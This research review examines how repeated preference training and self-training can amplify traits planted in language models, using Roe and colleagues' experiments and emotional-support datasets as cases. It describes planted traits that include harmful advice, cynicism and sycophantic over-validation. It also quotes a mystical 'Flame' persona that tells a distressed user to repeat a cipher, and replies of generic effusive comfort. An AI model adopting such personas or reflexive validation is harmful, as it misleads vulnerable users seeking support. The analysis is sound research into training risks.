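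Roe and colleagues assumed that users always prefer the newest model. In each round, the preferred replies came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, which lacked the trait. The next model and the reference model both started as copies of the latest model, so training limited how far the next model could drift from the latest one, rather than from the original.

Suppose that one round of training can raise a trait's score by at most 10 points, and that the original model scores 20. The score can never exceed 30 if every round restarts from the original model, but it can rise to 30, 40, 50 and beyond if each round continues from the last.

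The lucky trait grew stronger in every run with at least 80 pairs per round, and bliss also grew strongly. Cynicism about people grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly grew. When each round restarted from the original model, scores mostly stayed flat. The one exception used a constant learning rate and large batches, and its scores stopped rising after the second round.

Continuing from the previous model isn't enough by itself to produce reliable amplification. Hopelessness behaved much the same under SFT whichever model a round started from, and documents produced no clear amplification when a single model kept training on its own output. Amplification occurred reliably only when continued training was combined with a preference for the same direction every time. This fits the distinction between drift and selection in the theory of model collapse.

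A preferred trait can also grow without anyone deliberately introducing it. Zhan and colleagues' models, for instance, became more repetitive when training rewarded quality alone. Roe and colleagues advise companies that keep updating a model on user feedback to watch for traits that raters like too much, such as exaggerated positivity. Traits grew most under DPO, but Roe and colleagues didn't run it on hopelessness or on sycophancy, the trait most like excessive validation.

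### From mysticism to short reassurances

Of the replies in the experiment, the amplified bliss replies are closest in tone to synthetic counselling. In a seed example, a user says they feel invisible, and the model calls itself "the Flame", tells them the Spiral sees all, and asks them to repeat a cipher. After several rounds of DPO, a reply about panic consists almost entirely of very short comforting sentences, including "You're not broken" and "I'm holding space for you."

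This reply no longer uses the mystical vocabulary, but it is still effusively comforting. It doesn't follow the standard sequence of empathy tactics, since its only practical suggestion is to let the panic pass. It asks no question and mentions nothing specific about the person, so it would suit almost any frightened person. This is only one printed example, but average sentence length in the bliss run that Roe and colleagues measured also fell sharply by the fourth round. The coherence score fell much less, so an automatic coherence check might not have filtered out these replies.

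For the lucky trait, the researchers also measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next words at each point in a reply. The branching factor rose at first as the trait grew, so the model was not simply settling on one stock answer. It fell sharply only in the three runs that became incoherent. A model's attitude can apparently become more uniform while its wording becomes less predictable.

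### Average strength and emotional range

Roe and colleagues tracked the average strength of one planted trait, but an average can stay the same while variety disappears. Suppose three answers score 20, 50 and 80 for hopelessness in one round, and 50, 50 and 50 several rounds later. The average is still 50, so they would record the trait as stable even though the mild and the desperate answers are both gone.

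*SIGMA* (2026) illustrates the difference by using a geometric measure to track how much the variety in a model's output contracts over repeated self-training. One version of this measure contracted more than ten times as far when each round continued from the previous model's weights as when each round restarted from the base model. Yet Roe and colleagues saw no trait grow when they trained one model continually on its own documents. The experiments used different models and data, but variety may well shrink even when the average strength of a trait doesn't rise.

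Reusing random seeds can also make a model lose variety quickly. *Break Step* (2026) describes a small model trained for three rounds on 2,100 of its own continuations, starting from the base weights each time. Its vocabulary quickly became less varied, but only when the software reused the same seeds, which repeated the same accidents of sampling in every round. All seven model versions that had lost variety with reused seeds kept it when the seeds were independent. If tone narrows after a few rounds, it makes sense to check the seed setting before blaming recursive training.

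The format of Roe and colleagues' experiment also limits what it can show about support. Each prompt is a single message, so the model never has to respond to someone who rejects its comfort or whose distress rises or falls over a conversation. They acknowledge that twelve questions per trait is a small test. The planted traits are also exaggerated. Synthetic counselling conversations have a milder slant, shared by thousands of examples, which might persist more easily than a mystical persona or might just be harder to measure.

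### Support datasets that reach a second round

Developers of support models often reuse one another's data. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) turns ExTES into ESC-Pro, a set of preferred and rejected replies for further training. Human raters scored the preferred replies slightly higher than the ExTES originals. Qi and Inaba's planner expands short synthetic dialogues into long ones, and SSConv's prompts contain examples from ESConv. Such reuse can pass on subjects and phrasing, but it is a second round of training on model-written data only when the model writing the new data was trained on an earlier model's output.

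Ye and colleagues' 2025 paper introduced a self-improvement method that runs for two rounds. They first fine-tuned a model, M0, on ESConv plus 500 general instructions. M0 wrote the supporter's next reply in unfinished conversations from ExTES and ServeForEmo, inferred the user's personality and emotional state, and rewrote the reply to suit them. In each DPO pair, the rewritten reply was preferred and the first attempt was rejected. Training on these pairs produced M1, which went through the same steps to produce M2.

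M2 learned from replies by M1, which had learned from replies by M0, all in conversations that other language models had begun. Each round of training started from the previous model, as in the setting where Roe and colleagues saw traits grow. The preferred replies were revisions by the same model, whereas Roe and colleagues preferred a newer model's replies and rejected the original model's. Ye and colleagues also added an SFT term to the loss to keep training stable.

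Ye and colleagues found no harm from the second round on the measures they used. The share of distinct word pairs rose between M0 and M2 for all three base models, from 90.7% to 94.2% for Qwen. Fifty students who talked to the Llama versions found M1 and M2 more engaging, helpful and informative than M0. The researchers didn't measure emotional range or report how often each model validated its users.

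Two rounds may also be too few to reveal a problem. Roe and colleagues looked for amplification only from the fourth round, and in their DPO runs the early models scored about the same as the original. A developer could check earlier by labelling a few hundred preference pairs before training on them. If the rewritten replies contain more validation than the first attempts, every round pushes the model further towards validation.
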